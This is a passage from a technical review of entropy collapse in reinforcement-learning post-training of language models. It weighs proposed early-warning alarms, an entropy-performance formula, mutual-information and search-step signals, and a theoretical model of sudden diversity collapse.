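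High entropy can be misleading. In another experiment, Aphale and Liu retrained the deepest checkpoint with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give every token a little probability. The retrained model had the highest entropy in the study and the lowest peak pass@10, 0.214. They argue that entropy is informative only when it reflects a choice among plausible continuations, which seems right. They also say that smoothing lowers the probability of a correct answer, but measured pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose from 0.187 to 0.600. At that accuracy, nearly all groups of eight answers should include both right and wrong ones, so a lack of reward variance doesn't explain the failure either, at least at the start.

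### Waiting until the reward levels off

Entropy normally falls as a model becomes confident in good answers, so an alarm based on entropy alone may go off in successful runs. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, tried to avoid this with a second condition. They trained an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Their rule compares moving averages of entropy H and of the answer score a, taken w updates apart:

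H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

Here u is the current update, and δ_H and δ_a are tolerances. Training counts as collapsed when both conditions hold for several checks in a row. The developers then return to a checkpoint from before the collapse, increase the bonus for high entropy and reduce the learning rate by a quarter.

The one run shown resumed from step 20 with the bonus and the lower learning rate. Entropy recovered, and the agent ended up with a higher validation score than in the original continuation. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The resumed run's final score was 42.3% with 75 rounds of tool use allowed, while the reported model scored 35.7% with 50, so the larger allowance may account for some of the improvement. Restarting, the bonus and the lower learning rate could also each have contributed.

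The second condition also has a drawback, because the rule can't trigger until the score has stopped rising, so it detects a stall rather than predicting one. It also can't distinguish a premature stall from a model that has reached its best possible score. A flat average fitness in an evolutionary algorithm is ambiguous in the same way.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. The log records only the two endpoints, and the published curve between them is interpolated, so it can't show whether entropy fell before the reward levelled off.

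Even with full records, the result would depend on the rule's settings. If entropy had fallen evenly, it would have dropped by about 0.005 in any 10 steps and 0.024 in any 50. With δ_H at 0.01, the rule could go off with a window of 50 steps but never with a window of 10. Tai and colleagues do not give values for the window, the tolerances or the number of checks, so nobody can apply their exact rule to another run.

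The second condition does help with a later version of Verma's agent. Its entropy drifted down from about 0.73 towards 0.64, while its accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points between steps 500 and 750. An alarm based on falling entropy might have stopped this run, but under the rule from *Long-MDR* it would have continued as long as the score was rising.

### Entropy and performance across runs

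Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a formula linking performance R to entropy H:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to a model's training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, performance is 0.16 at an entropy of 1, 0.37 at 0.5, 0.48 at 0.1 and 0.50 at zero. The model has made most of its possible improvement well before entropy reaches zero. If the formula holds, entropy indicates how much more a model can improve.

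Entropy would then predict when learning will level off, but not when performance will fall. When *a* is positive, *R* always rises as *H* falls, so the formula cannot describe a run in which both fall, as they did in the deepest Qwen checkpoint's run.

In Aphale and Liu's DeepSeek results, checkpoints with very different initial entropies reached nearly the same peak performance. This doesn't fit well with their summary that a model's initial entropy determines the ceiling on its performance.

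Other experiments are relevant to the relation but don't test the formula. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's entropy had largely run out by about step 175, and its test score levelled off at around the same step. This is consistent with the idea that learning stops when entropy is exhausted, but because the two happened together, the exhaustion of entropy gave no early warning of the plateau.

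*RC-GRPO* (2026) found different relationships between entropy and reward in two runs from the same starting model. With its own method, which conditions the model on reward, entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037 while reward improved, and the correlation was −0.15. With standard GRPO, entropy rose from 0.029 to 0.066, and the correlation was +0.49. Cui's formula implies a negative correlation, so the second run does not fit it.

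High entropy can be a bad sign too. *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports that a small entropy bonus slowed the fall in entropy, but it still ended at about 0.06 and performance dropped. A bonus three times as large made entropy rise sharply and substantially reduced performance. The paper's own method let entropy fall slowly and did best on a mathematics competition.

In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy rose sharply as reward collapse began, for both models and both datasets tested. Suppressing updates to the tokens expected to raise entropy most made training more stable, while suppressing updates to those expected to lower it most sped up collapse. An alarm triggered only by low entropy would miss this kind of failure.

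No single entropy threshold could suit all these runs. The best *RC-GRPO* run finished with an entropy of 0.037, below the 0.06 that *CE-GPPO* treats as a severe collapse. Verma found sustained entropies of about 0.8 in one group of runs and as high as 3.84 in another, and warns against comparing entropy across tasks.

### Signals that moved earlier

The clearest cases of a signal changing before performance falls involve other measurements. *RAGEN-2* (2026) studied agents whose reasoning stayed fluent but gradually stopped depending on the question. Entropy can miss this change. An agent that picks one of eight stock paragraphs at random for every question has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, but its reasoning carries no information about the question.

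The researchers therefore tracked mutual information, which measures how much one can tell about the input from the reasoning. It fell well before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. That early drop meets the first condition for an early warning, and in these runs mutual information was clearly more useful than entropy.

Verma tracked how many search steps an agent took per question. In four failed runs, this number became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell, and Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times its normal level. That threshold is a rule of thumb drawn from the same runs. Verma also reports in the summary that two of the four runs learned nothing, so it's unclear how far their reward could have fallen.

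*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives conditions under which a model that keeps concentrating on fewer strategies must eventually lose accuracy. This is a theoretical reason to monitor strategies as well as scores, and it explains why the narrowing would come before the loss of accuracy. However, developers can't use the result to predict how soon that loss will come.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to a full test of an early warning. Wang trained agents on household tasks in a text simulation and on online shopping, and gave some of them a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts could differ mainly in this extra reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so making the extra reward ten times smaller didn't help. Collapsed agents on the household tasks predicted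 their observations almost perfectly and almost never completed a task.

Wang derived an alarm from the principle that such a reward is dangerous while it still varies within a group of attempts and this variation dominates the comparison between them. In a set of held-out runs, the alarm went off 13 to 73 steps before each of the three collapses and gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. A later evaluation found that the flagged healthy run was below its baseline, so that alarm may have been partly right.

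These counts are small. At 95% confidence, three detections out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and one false alarm in 11 with a rate as high as 36%. The collapses also had a single cause, and the alarm might not detect collapses with other causes. Still, this result covers lead time, false alarms and unseen runs together, which Aphale and Liu's does not. It does not show whether the alarm works better than simply watching the success rate.

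### The argument that some collapses give no warning

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that for a large class of systems, no entropy-based alarm can work. Their model has N possible outputs, each with a share p. In every round, feedback raises each share to a power α and rescales the results, and a fraction β of fresh data spread evenly over all outputs is then mixed in:

new share = (1 − β) × p^α / Σ p^α + β/N

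When α is above 1, feedback favours outputs that are already common. A language model repeatedly retrained on its own samples at temperature T has α = 1/T, if it reproduces the distribution of those samples exactly.

If all outputs start equally common and one gains a slight lead, each round multiplies that lead by α(1 − β). The lead grows only if this product is above 1, so the threshold is α = 1/(1 − β). For β = 0.003, the threshold is about 1.003. With 50 outputs and α just above the threshold, one output ends up with about 82% of the total, and the effective number of outputs falls from 50 to 3.3.

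Truong and Truong call this a first-order transition, meaning that the long-run outcome jumps at the threshold with no intermediate states. Before a gradual transition, a system often shows warning signs: it fluctuates more and recovers more slowly from disturbances. Truong and Truong conclude that these signs are absent here, and that developers can prevent collapse only by keeping α below the threshold.

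The argument assumes that the system starts with some diversity, that feedback reinforces common outputs, and that the supply of novelty is limited. The exact results also require the feedback to follow a power function and the fresh data to be perfectly even.

Fitness-proportionate selection in an evolutionary algorithm keeps the ratio between equally fit types the same on average, whereas the power above 1 in Truong and Truong's model widens it. They treat the two as approximately equal when selection is weak, but this removes the difference that produces the jump. RLVR may be closer to their model, since common correct answers also pull ahead of equally good but rarer ones in the ModeBench study's simplified model.

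The claim that there is no warning also conflicts with the model's equations. With β = 0.003, a small disturbance takes about 6 rounds to halve when α is 0.9 and about 230 rounds when α is 1.0. Recovery slows sharply as α approaches the threshold, which is the classic warning sign that Truong and Truong say is missing. To use it, a developer would have to disturb the system, or observe its fluctuations, while α was still changing slowly.

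The jump is between different settings of α, so collapse within a single run can still be gradual. If α is fixed at 1.02, an output's lead grows by only 1.7% per round and takes about 41 rounds to double. Truong and Truong prove that collapse takes longer the closer α is to the threshold. In their simulations at 1.5 times the threshold, collapse took fewer than 20 rounds.

Entropy is a poor early sign of such a collapse. If one of 50 equally common outputs doubles its share from 2% to 4%, entropy falls only from 3.912 to 3.904. The share of the most common output would show the change much sooner, given enough samples to measure it.

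Truong and Truong tested the theory on a small language model with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, which they trained repeatedly on its own output. Diversity did jump, but at a threshold about 15% higher than predicted. This supports the theory for that kind of training, which does not reward correct answers.

The gradual declines in RLVR runs do not refute the theorem. In Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs, entropy fell over hundreds of steps, by 37% for the shallowest checkpoint and 78% for the deepest. The model also predicts a slow fall when α is slightly above the threshold, and none of these experiments varied the strength of feedback to look for a jump.

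These runs count against the broader advice that monitoring entropy is useless in AI training, because entropy fell over a long period and developers had time to see it. But entropy also fell in runs that went well. Verma's first run is not evidence either way, because its entropy could have fallen from 0.188 to 0.070 suddenly or steadily.
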